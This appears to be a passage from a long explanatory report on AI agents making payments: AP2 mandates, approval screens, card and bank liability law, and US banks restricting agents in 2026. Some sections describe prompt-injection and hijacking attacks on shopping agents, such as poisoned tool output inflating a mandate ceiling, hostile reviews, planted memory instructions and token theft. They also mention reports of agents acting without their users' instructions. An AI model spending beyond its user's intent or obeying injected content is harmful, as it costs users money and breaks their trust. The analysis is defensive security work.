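The pricing problem is more fundamental, because AI models can do a lot of hidden "thinking" before they give a short answer. Ling and colleagues prove that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest buyers and limit what a seller loses to buyers who deliberately trigger hidden work. Across ten commercial models, they estimate that such buyers could inflate the cost by a factor of 35 to 3,213. Their proposed defences cut the cost of reasoning per request by 47% and added 2.8% in overhead.

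In all five cases the attacker is the buyer and the seller bears the loss, so the analysis doesn't show that x402 puts a user's wallet at unusual risk. It does expose a gap that also affects the user. A signature for one cent proves that her agent agreed to pay a certain seller that amount, but not which of the seller's one-cent items the agent was supposed to buy.

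## Recording what the user approved

A one-time card or an x402 signature leaves no reliable record of what the user agreed to buy, so nobody can check afterwards whether the agent bought the right thing. The user can approve each purchase as it comes up, or approve a rule in advance for the agent to follow, such as "buy this cartridge when it costs $40 or less".

### Approving a purchase or a rule

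Approving each purchase lets the user catch a gift card in the basket or a cartridge for the wrong printer, but some purchases can't wait until she is available. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, lets users approve each purchase or give approval in advance. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000.

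The user can approve a rule once, when she has time to think, but it covers purchases she hasn't seen. Software also has to be able to enforce the rule. It can easily check a price against a $1,000 limit, but "close to the main stage" is harder to check because AP2's standard limit on goods is a list of acceptable product numbers. Somebody has to turn the phrase into particular seats, and if the model does it, the list may contain the wrong ones. If a seller can't tell whether an order fits the user's request, it can require her to come back and confirm.

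### What an approval screen needs to show

A useful approval screen shows the payee, the item, the total and whether the payment repeats. The payee's web address should appear beside its name, since a fake shop can copy a name. On a marketplace, the screen should also identify the seller. The item and quantity should come from the shop's basket, because the agent's description may be wrong. The total has to include fees and tips, which made up more than half of Operator's $31.43 egg order. If the screen shows only today's charge, the user can't tell a $38 purchase from a $38 monthly subscription.

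A user approving a rule also needs to see the highest amount it allows, when it expires, and any limit it lacks, for example "can pay any shop".

The sample screen in AP2's documentation shows a purchase of one adult Holland Lop rabbit, with the merchant's name, the unit price and a total of $150. It has no line for whether the payment recurs, which a general-purpose screen would need.

Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the same data that the payment will use. The model must not draw it, because a hijacked model could display "printer ink, $38" while requesting a payment of $88. AP2 calls the component that shows this screen the trusted surface and forbids any language model in it. The trusted surface can be part of the agent's app, a phone's operating system, a digital wallet or a banking app. If the screen includes the agent's explanation of the purchase, as Link's approval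 request does, the explanation should appear separately from the facts.

Even then, the payment can differ from what the screen showed. In AP2's sample, the agent assembles a request containing both the text to display and the details the user will sign. The trusted surface has to make sure that the two match. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, recommends that the surface sign only the exact data it displayed. It also warns that a hostile tool could show a prompt that imitates the real approval screen. A confirmation in the user's banking app is harder to imitate than one in the chat.

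### How carefully people read

People pay little attention to permission screens they see often. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android phone users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Payment screens are shorter and involve money, so people may read them more carefully, but the study is a reason not to assume they will.

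Fraudulent payment requests are also rare, about one every two years in the earlier example, so they are easy to miss. Like Debi and colleagues, Aviv and colleagues didn't test how many a human shopper would catch. It seems safest to assume that a user will notice an unfamiliar shop or a doubled total but may miss a slightly different product. Software can help by approving routine orders under a rule and highlighting changes since the last order.

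### The European rule on amounts and payees

European law already ties an approval to specific details of a payment. For most online payments, banks there must use strong customer authentication, which means confirming the payer's identity in two independent ways, such as her phone and her fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), in its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, also requires the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate an authentication code specific to both. This requirement is called dynamic linking. If the amount or payee changes, the code becomes invalid. When the payer agrees to a hold on her card, as with some grocery orders, the code has to match the amount of the hold.

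If this rule applied to the ink order, the user would confirm "$38 to the ink shop" in her banking app. The resulting code wouldn't work if a hostile review later led the agent to raise the order to $88. But it would still work if the review led the agent to replace the cartridge with a $38 gift card from the same shop, because dynamic linking doesn't cover the goods.

Dynamic linking fits individual approvals better than rules agreed in advance. The European Banking Authority notes in a published answer that a payer can approve several payments together, but the code must then be specific to their total and to the particular payees. A user who lets her agent spend up to $40 at any of three shops hasn't approved an exact amount or a single payee. *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists strong customer authentication among the unsettled questions and reports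 that the EU's agent payments were pilots as of March.

In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected the EU to publish a new payments regulation in the second half of 2026. Firms would have to comply from the first half of 2028, and new technical standards on authentication would come out before then.

### Roles and mandates in AP2

AP2 links the user's approval to the goods as well as the payment. Google introduced the protocol in September 2025. In April 2026, it released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent, and donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards such as passkeys (Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

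The designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker. A merchant or payment company may use a model to communicate, but ordinary code has to carry out the checks. The protocol has five roles:

| Role | In the ink purchase | Main responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping agent | The user's agent | Fills the basket and drafts the mandates |
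| Trusted surface | The approval screen | Shows the mandates to the user and gets her consent |
| Merchant | The ink shop | Signs the basket and checks that the user authorised it |
| Credential provider | The user's digital wallet | Checks the payment's authorisation and releases a payment token |
| Merchant payment processor | The shop's payment company | Checks that the token belongs to this basket and processes the payment |

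One company can play several roles. The agent's provider can also run the trusted surface, for example, as long as no model controls it.

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signature lets others check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. The **checkout mandate** goes to the shop and covers the goods. The **payment mandate** goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network, and covers the payee, the amount and the card. (In the first version, which PayPal describes on its developer blog, there were separate "cart" and "intent" mandates.)

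A shared hash connects the two mandates. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The shop signs a checkout that lists the items and prices, and both mandates contain the hash of that signed checkout, so a payment approved for one basket can't be used for another. The payment companies can check the connection without learning what the user bought.

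AP2 has two models for signing mandates. In one, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside party, such as the user's bank, has issued to her. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after she agrees. The shop then has to trust the provider to sign only with her consent, and the provider must keep the key out of the agent's reach.

### The ink purchase with the user present

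AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase in which the user approves the final basket. For the ink, it would run as follows:

1. The agent puts one $38 cartridge in the basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout.
2. The agent chooses one of the cards available from the credential provider.
3. It drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user. She confirms with her fingerprint, and it signs the mandates.
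5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate, and the shop compares the mandate with the current basket.
7. The processor checks that the token and the basket belong together, then takes the payment.
8. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

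The payment token resembles the limited credentials in the previous section, but the credential provider releases it only after checking the user's approval.

### The same purchase with the user absent

Suppose the cartridge costs $46 today, and the user wants it once the price falls to $40 or less. She has no final basket to approve yet, so she signs two open mandates, which contain limits. The open checkout mandate allows one cartridge of a particular model from the ink shop. The open payment mandate allows up to $40 to that shop until Friday night. Both name a key that belongs to her agent, so someone who steals the mandates can't use them without that key.

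On Thursday the price drops to $38. The agent gets a signed checkout from the shop, then uses its own key to sign two closed mandates for that basket. It presents the open and closed mandates together. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits before it issues a token, and the shop checks the goods against those limits.

The limits available in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range of amounts, a list of payees, permitted cards and a range of dates. A mandate for repeated purchases can also set their frequency, number and total budget. In the sample, the mandate has a $200 limit and lasts an hour, and the agent spends $199. AP2's main specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task.

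The two versions of the ink purchase respond differently to tampering:

| Problem after the user signs | User present | User absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The price changes to $44 | The new checkout has a different hash, so the user has to approve it | The credential provider refuses, because $44 is over the limit; $39 would go through |
| A $38 gift card replaces the cartridge | The hash doesn't match, so the shop refuses the order | The shop refuses, because the gift card isn't on the list of acceptable items |
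| Someone submits the same closed mandates again | They can't pay for a new basket; the shop and payment companies have to recognise a repeat of the old one | The same |
| The agent tries to buy a second cartridge | The user has to approve a new basket | The agent's software must not sign it; the payment companies may also block it |

When a shop or credential provider can't confirm that an order meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final basket. The agent can therefore handle routine orders alone and refer unclear ones to the user.

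When the user is absent, the shop compares the order with her list, and the payment companies normally see only the payee and the amount. A dishonest shop could therefore skip the check and charge $38 for something else. The signed checkout would help the user dispute the charge later, but it wouldn't stop the payment.

The last row of the table also depends on choices outside the specification. Unless a mandate allows repeated purchases, the agent's software must not sign a second order under it without a receipt rejecting the first. Ordinary code should enforce this rule, because a hijacked model might try to sign several orders. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping orders but don't have to. A buyer should ask whether they do, since five orders under a $40 mandate could cost $200. If the mandate can draw only on a one-time card, the issuer provides a second safeguard.

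AP2 also doesn't establish that the goods arrived. Goenka and colleagues criticise it for assuming that merchants are honest and for having no way to verify that a seller has done what it promised before being paid. Their TessPay design would hold the payment in escrow until the seller supplied proof. This suits digital services better than parcels, because software can more easily check that a digital service was delivered.

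### When the agent is misled before signing

Aviv and colleagues published their analysis of version 0.2 in August 2026. They compared five ways to build a system around AP2:

- One shopping agent deals with one merchant agent.
- Each agent also has its own separate tool server.
- Several sub-agents work on each side.
- The shopping agent deals with a marketplace that represents many sellers.
- The shopper's and merchant's agents use the same tool server.

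They identified 48 threats, eight of which they rated high in at least one of these architectures. To score each threat, they averaged a conventional severity rating with a rating for features of AI agents, such as autonomy and memory, then subtracted 3% because the attacks are demonstrations. Poisoning what the agent reads before it drafts a mandate scored 8.3 and 6.5 on the two scales, for a final score of 7.2, just over the 7.0 threshold for a high rating.

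One person assigned the original scores. Eight outside raters then scored a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band, which is good evidence that others can apply the method consistently. The scores assume that a system has no added defences and don't estimate how often attacks would happen.

No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so Aviv and colleagues built their own testbed and developed five demonstrations covering all eight high-rated threats. In the one most relevant to approval, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50:

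1. A software update changes the instructions of a sub-agent that should report any mandate exceeding the user's request. It now accepts exceptions that seem justified.
2. A dishonest merchant writes in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and no payee.
4. The shopping agent drafts an open payment mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on payees.
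5. The trusted surface shows both facts but presents them as room for changes at checkout. The user sees no warning and approves.
6. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

Every signature in this purchase is valid, and the payment stays within the limits of the mandate the user approved. But she wanted to spend no more than $50. If an attacker misled the agent before she signed, a valid signature shows only what she approved, not that the purchase matches what she wanted.

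AP2's documentation argues that even when an attacker leads the agent to a bad product, the mandate's limits cap the damage. That is true if the limits are right. In the camera example, the attacker manipulates the limits themselves, so the mandate enforces an $80 ceiling the user never intended.

Aviv and colleagues propose using ordinary code to enforce the user's limit and refuse any higher ceiling. The screen should state the exact maximum and warn if the mandate allows payment to anyone. This only works if the $50 limit reaches the checking program without passing through the model. The simplest way is for the user to type it into a separate field. If the model extracts the limit from the chat, a mistake can end up in both the mandate and the check.

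The other four demonstrations exploit weaknesses around the mandates:

| Attack | What makes it possible | Proposed fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A competitor's tool imitates a shop's price tool, learns live transaction numbers and uses them to make requests to the credential provider | Nobody checks which server answers or which role is calling | Tie each tool to one server and require callers to sign their requests |
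| A small merchant obtains a payment token issued for another shop's customer | The credential provider stores all shops' tokens together without recording whose they are | Label each token with its shop and check the label |
| A web address with one wrong character leads the agent to an endpoint that uses the older AP2 version, which lacks some replay protections | The agent accepts addresses that nearly match | Require an exact match |
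| A fraudster with a stolen card reports a low fraud risk and a completed identity check | Payment companies trust an unsigned field that the fraudster's agent filled in | Accept only signed risk information from an approved source |

These attacks work on a system that has the weakness listed in the middle column. The demonstrations therefore show implementers what to check, but not how many real systems are vulnerable. The camera example also assumes the user's approval, and none of the tests measured how a card issuer, which might block some of the payments, would respond.

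Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner to look for such weaknesses in AP2 systems. With all its methods switched on, it detected between 50% and 100% of the threats in each architecture they tested. When each side used several sub-agents, as in the camera example, it missed attacks that poisoned what an agent reads. A clean scan therefore doesn't replace a trial purchase in which a merchant asks for a higher ceiling.

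### Mastercard's and Visa's schemes

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which is compatible with AP2 and, according to Google, creates a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised an agent to take. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is drawing on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent to develop specifications for purchases by agents.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, is more about the agent's identity. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can distinguish an approved agent from other automated traffic. This helps the shop decide whether to serve the agent, but a genuine agent can still order the wrong ink. Visa's agent tokens, described in the previous section, deal with spending limits.

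A shop has to support these schemes before a user can benefit from them. For example, the Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) requires a shop to sign its prices and items, but only if the shop and the shopping platform both use the extension. On an ordinary checkout page, the user's software can save a copy of the approved payee, items, total and recurrence, with the time and the card's last four digits. This copy is weaker evidence in a dispute because the shop hasn't signed it, but the software can compare it with the basket before paying and with the card statement afterwards.

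## Revoking access and settling who bears the loss

Suppose the user compares her saved copy of the ink order with her card statement and finds a charge of $88 instead of $38. She first has to prevent further payments. Who pays the extra $50 depends on what went wrong, which credential the agent held and how soon she tells her bank.

### What to do after a suspicious payment

1. Stop the agent. End the session and switch off any scheduled tasks. Don't ask the agent for an explanation yet, because a hijacked agent may go on spending while it answers.
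2. Cancel the credential at the issuer. Deleting a card from the agent's settings leaves the number valid for anyone who has copied it. On the same call, tell the bank that the agent may no longer make payments, and note the time and a reference number.
3. End logged-in sessions. From a device the agent can't reach, change the passwords and sign out every browser at the bank, the shop and the email account.
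4. Preserve evidence. Save the chat, the approval record, the order confirmation and, if possible, the page that misled the agent. Ask the agent's developer for its trace before it expires.
5. Purge memory and logs. Delete saved memories, notes and files that contain the credential, then the chat itself.
6. Dispute the charge. Give the issuer the evidence and an honest account of what the agent had permission to do.

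Deleting the chat at once may destroy the only proof of what the user asked for. If the issuer has cancelled the card, the number in the chat no longer works, so keeping the chat for a few weeks does little harm. A bank password in the same chat is dangerous until the user changes it. The agent's memory needs checking even if it contains no credential, because an attacker may have planted an instruction there for a later session.

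The work differs a lot between credentials:

| | Standing card | Bank login | Ephemeral card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping payments | Freeze the card, then replace the number | Change the password, end every session and ask the bank to block transfers | Usually nothing, because the card has closed; cancel it if unused |
| What can survive | Charges the issuer has already approved; cards saved at shops, since card networks can pass the new number to merchants | New payees, scheduled payments, a changed phone number, connected apps | A late capture; the agent's ability to request another card |
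| What to check | Every charge since the agent got the number | Every transfer and changed setting since the agent's first login | One charge against one order |
| What else stops working | Subscriptions and bills paid with the card | Other apps that use the login | Nothing |

A bank login takes the most work because the agent could change settings as well as pay. It also has the strictest legal deadlines.

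### Credit cards under Regulation Z

In the United States, Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50 or the amount taken before she notified the issuer, whichever is less. Use is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule, with official comments, as *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*.

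For online purchases she normally owes nothing, because an issuer can charge the $50 only if it has provided a way to identify the person using the card. According to the comments, a card number typed into a website doesn't meet that condition, even with the expiry date and security code.

Before holding a cardholder liable, the issuer has to investigate reasonably. It can compare the purchase with her earlier ones and check where the goods went, but it can't reject her claim just because she hasn't filed a police report. These checks work better against a stranger with a stolen number than against a hijacked agent, which may shop where she usually shops and use her own address. If the issuer goes to court, the statute reproduced by OpenJurist requires it to prove that the conditions for her liability are met.

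The protection doesn't apply when a cardholder gives her card to someone, such as a relative or coworker, who spends more than she allowed. She is liable for any excess spent before she tells the issuer that this person may no longer use the card.

A separate procedure covers billing errors, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived. It requires written notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. The $50 limit doesn't depend on this procedure, and a phone call is enough to notify the issuer of unauthorised use.

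### Bank accounts under Regulation E

Regulation E, a federal rule, covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. Under *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), the limit on a customer's liability depends on how quickly they act.

| When she tells the bank | The most she can owe |
| --- | --- |
| Within two business days of learning that her card or login was lost or stolen | $50 |
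| After those two days | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | Also everything taken after the 60 days and before she tells the bank |

To charge her for transfers that followed a missed deadline, the bank has to show that earlier notice would have prevented them.

Say a user learns on Monday that a thief has her bank login and has taken $300. If she calls the bank on Tuesday, she owes $50. If the thief takes another $900 on Friday and she calls only after that, she can owe $500. If she still hasn't called when the 60 days end and the thief then takes another $3,000, she can owe $3,500.

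Under Regulation E, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers (eCFR). The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026, effective May 21) explicitly counts a username and password as an access device.

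SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* discusses a friend who goes out to buy one ingredient and adds a few things for themself. If the friend pays with a borrowed debit card, the exception leaves the cardholder with the whole bill, even though she agreed to only one ingredient.

Because of the exception, someone who disconnects an agent in the agent's app also has to tell the bank. She can do so by phone, in person or in writing, and the notice counts even if it never reaches the right employee.

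Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts, while Regulation Z's $50 limit also covers businesses. However, an issuer that provides at least ten cards for a company's employees can agree with the company on different terms. A firm with three employees and twenty agents would have a good argument for keeping the limit, because the comments bar issuers from using this exception when a business clearly couldn't give cards to ten employees.

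### Three kinds of loss

| What happened | Credit card | Bank login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | Probably the user's loss | Probably the user's loss |
| An attacker hijacks the agent and makes it pay | Unclear, with a fair argument for the user | Unclear, with a stronger argument for the bank |
| A thief copies the credential from a log and uses it | Normally nothing for the user to pay | $50 if she reports it promptly, more if she is slow |

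If a user asks for one $38 cartridge and the agent buys $88 of ink, the rule about relatives and coworkers fits closely, because she supplied the card and the agent bought more than she asked for. She may also have benefited if she keeps the extra ink. Her better options are to return it, ask the agent's provider to pay, or dispute a billing error if the shop charged the wrong amount. A signed mandate could help by showing what she approved.

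Liability is much simpler when a thief steals a card number from a log. The user gave the number to the agent's provider, not to the thief, so the thief had no authority to use it. The user doesn't need to prove which log leaked. The issuer bears the loss or, often, passes it to the shop that accepted the number.

Hijacking is the hardest case to classify. Under the comments on Regulation Z, a transaction is unauthorised if a person obtained the card by fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud". The user can argue that the attacker who wrote the hostile review initiated the $88 purchase. The issuer can reply that her own agent placed the order with a card she had given it, and that the attacker only persuaded it to. Regulation E's comment on fraud is narrower because it covers only a person who obtained the access device through fraud, and an attacker who steers an agent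 may never obtain it.

How much the user loses to a hostile review therefore depends on what it makes the agent do. She normally owes nothing if the agent reveals her card number and the attacker uses it, but she may owe the full amount if the agent buys a gift card. Hiding the credential helps mostly in the first case, where the law already protects her well.

### Where the law is unsettled

Neither regulation was written with AI agents in mind. Regulation E defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. Under one reading, the agent is the user's tool, so the user made the payment. Under another, the company running the agent is the person who made the payment, but the user had given that company access. If the agent overspends, the user bears the loss under both readings. The readings matter more after a hijacking, because each makes it harder to treat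 the attacker as the person who made the payment.

The agent's provider may have duties of its own. OBA's *Reg E FAQs*, a bankers' association guide to the CFPB's views on payment apps, explains that an app company can be responsible under Regulation E if it issues its own login for transfers, doesn't hold the customer's account and has no agreement with the bank. An agent company with a similar payment service might fall under the same rule, but one that only types the customer's bank password into a website probably wouldn't.

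Under both regulations, a contract can lower a customer's liability for unauthorised payments but can't raise it above the legal limit. A bank may argue that its terms don't raise her liability, because they only confirm that she authorised her agent. That argument is reasonable when the agent misreads an instruction, but less convincing when the agent has been hijacked, because a bank that could define fraud as authorisation could avoid the limit altogether.

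Lawyers expect court disputes over who bears the loss. Financial services attorneys told Law360 that agents could test the limits of existing consumer protection law (*AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*). In a financial technology newsletter, Beliūnas (2026) argues that under Regulation E, sharing a password transfers liability to the customer (*Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*). This is right for ordinary overspending, but less settled for fraud.

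### The EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK has similar rules with a limit of £35. A record that someone used her login doesn't by itself prove that she consented, but a bank might argue that giving an agent her password was grossly negligent.

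Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund up to £85,000 per claim to most consumers whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer. US law has no equivalent general duty. It isn't clear how the UK rule, which is about deceived people, applies when the criminal deceives an agent instead.

### How US banks responded in autumn 2026

Large US banks began restricting outside agents in October. Faridi (2026) reported in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced its position during an earnings discussion on October 13. The bank warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands and said it would block outside agents while it built its own protective tools.

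*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes somewhat different policies at the other two banks. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or carry out transactions, but customers can still give some data-sharing services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorise. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

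The Axios report of agents apparently acting without their users' instructions came out on October 22, about a week after the first of these announcements. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had also restricted or blocked outside agents by the end of October.

Banks' policies on credit cards varied more. In November, JPMorgan was blocking agents that shopped with a card number a customer had given them, while agents were using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi (PYMNTS). A bank's policy on logins therefore does not reliably indicate whether agents can use its cards. A JPMorgan customer could still try one of Stripe's one-time cards.

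### New terms for customers

Wells Fargo updated its online agreement on November 24. In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Customers are responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank can restrict or block it.

The agreement is stricter than the summary. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a section that treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank doesn't review what agents do, even when they act on manipulated inputs. Customers have to revoke an agent's access themselves, keep evidence that they did, and notify the bank. Wells Fargo can also require them to register their agents. The definition of an agent includes software that isn't autonomous, so a scheduled bookkeeping script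 might qualify.

Much of this extends an older rule in the May version, which already made account owners responsible for all their human delegates' actions, including those "you did not want or intend". But that version also required a separate username for each delegate and let the owner limit some users to viewing the account. A customer who gives an agent her own password has no such controls.

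The new liability terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", so they can't remove the protections of Regulation E. How much this helps a customer whose agent was hijacked depends on who made the payment, which is unsettled. Business customers have less protection because the agreement states that the Regulation E liability rules don't apply to them.

Citi changed its terms in the same month. It now treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act if the customer gave the agent access, even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. PNC and Citizens also hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts (Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*).

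### Are the banks protecting customers or deposits?

The banks have good reasons for caution. They often can't tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions, and it isn't clear who bears the loss when it doesn't. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, told Daly that it is right to limit agents until they have verifiable digital credentials. His organisation develops standards for such credentials, so he has an interest in their adoption, but the problem he describes is real.

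Critics suspect that the banks also want to keep cheap deposits. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warns that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average. A customer who moved $10,000 out of an account paying that rate would earn at least $320 more a year.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. Lenders have raised the possible outflow with regulators, so critics have some basis for the motive they allege.

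Deposits can't be the whole explanation, because JPMorgan also blocks agents from shopping with its credit cards, even though it earns money when customers use them. Fraud and unsettled liability better explain that decision, although JPMorgan may also hope to direct customers to tools it controls. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that several large banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

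The restrictions on access and the new liability terms also need separate justifications. A bank prevents some losses by blocking agents, but if it makes customers pay for losses caused by hijacked agents, it only shifts those losses and has less reason to detect the hijacking.

In early December, California was examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shifted losses to customers who let agents into their accounts (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). During 2026, federal regulators gave banks more discretion over how they manage AI, while states added requirements (PYMNTS, *Banks Face a Patchwork of AI Rules as Washington Pushes Adoption*, 2026). The federal banking agencies also left AI agents out of their guidance, and state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens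 the financial system*, 2026).

Regulators had privately welcomed the October restrictions, according to Albu, and officials thought the law on authorisation and liability might need clarifying. An official can consistently support keeping agents out of accounts and object to terms that make customers bear the loss when an agent gains access.

### What the rules encourage people to do

The exception for furnished access gives customers a reason to share less. A customer who gives an agent a bank login can be liable for whatever the agent does until the customer calls the bank. With a $40 one-time card, the customer can't lose much more than $40, whoever is liable. Zero liability for card numbers stolen online, by contrast, gives cardholders little financial reason to protect their numbers, but gives issuers a strong reason to detect fraud or, like JPMorgan, to block agents.

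The same rules can also encourage people to hide their use of agents. If a customer reports that her agent made a strange payment, the bank may say she authorised it. She may get a refund if she says only that she doesn't recognise the payment, because it then looks like ordinary fraud. Misleading the bank is risky, because its records may show the agent's login and a false claim can itself be fraud. But if the rules treat honest customers worse, fewer customers will report honestly, and banks need those reports to learn how agents fail.

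Blocking has a similar weakness. Banks can easily block agents that identify themselves, but their customers may then switch to agents that are harder to recognise because they use the customer's own browser and password. Wells Fargo's power to require registration could help, but customers would have little reason to register if doing so didn't reduce their liability.

Banks could give customers a reason to disclose their agents by offering each agent its own login, with a spending limit set by the customer. This would extend the controls Wells Fargo already offers for human delegates. The bank could see which payments came from the agent, and the customer could cancel the agent's login without changing their own password. If the bank also covered losses from a hijacked agent when it failed to enforce the limit, both the bank and the customer would have a reason to keep the limit low and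 to make sure the bank could identify the agent.
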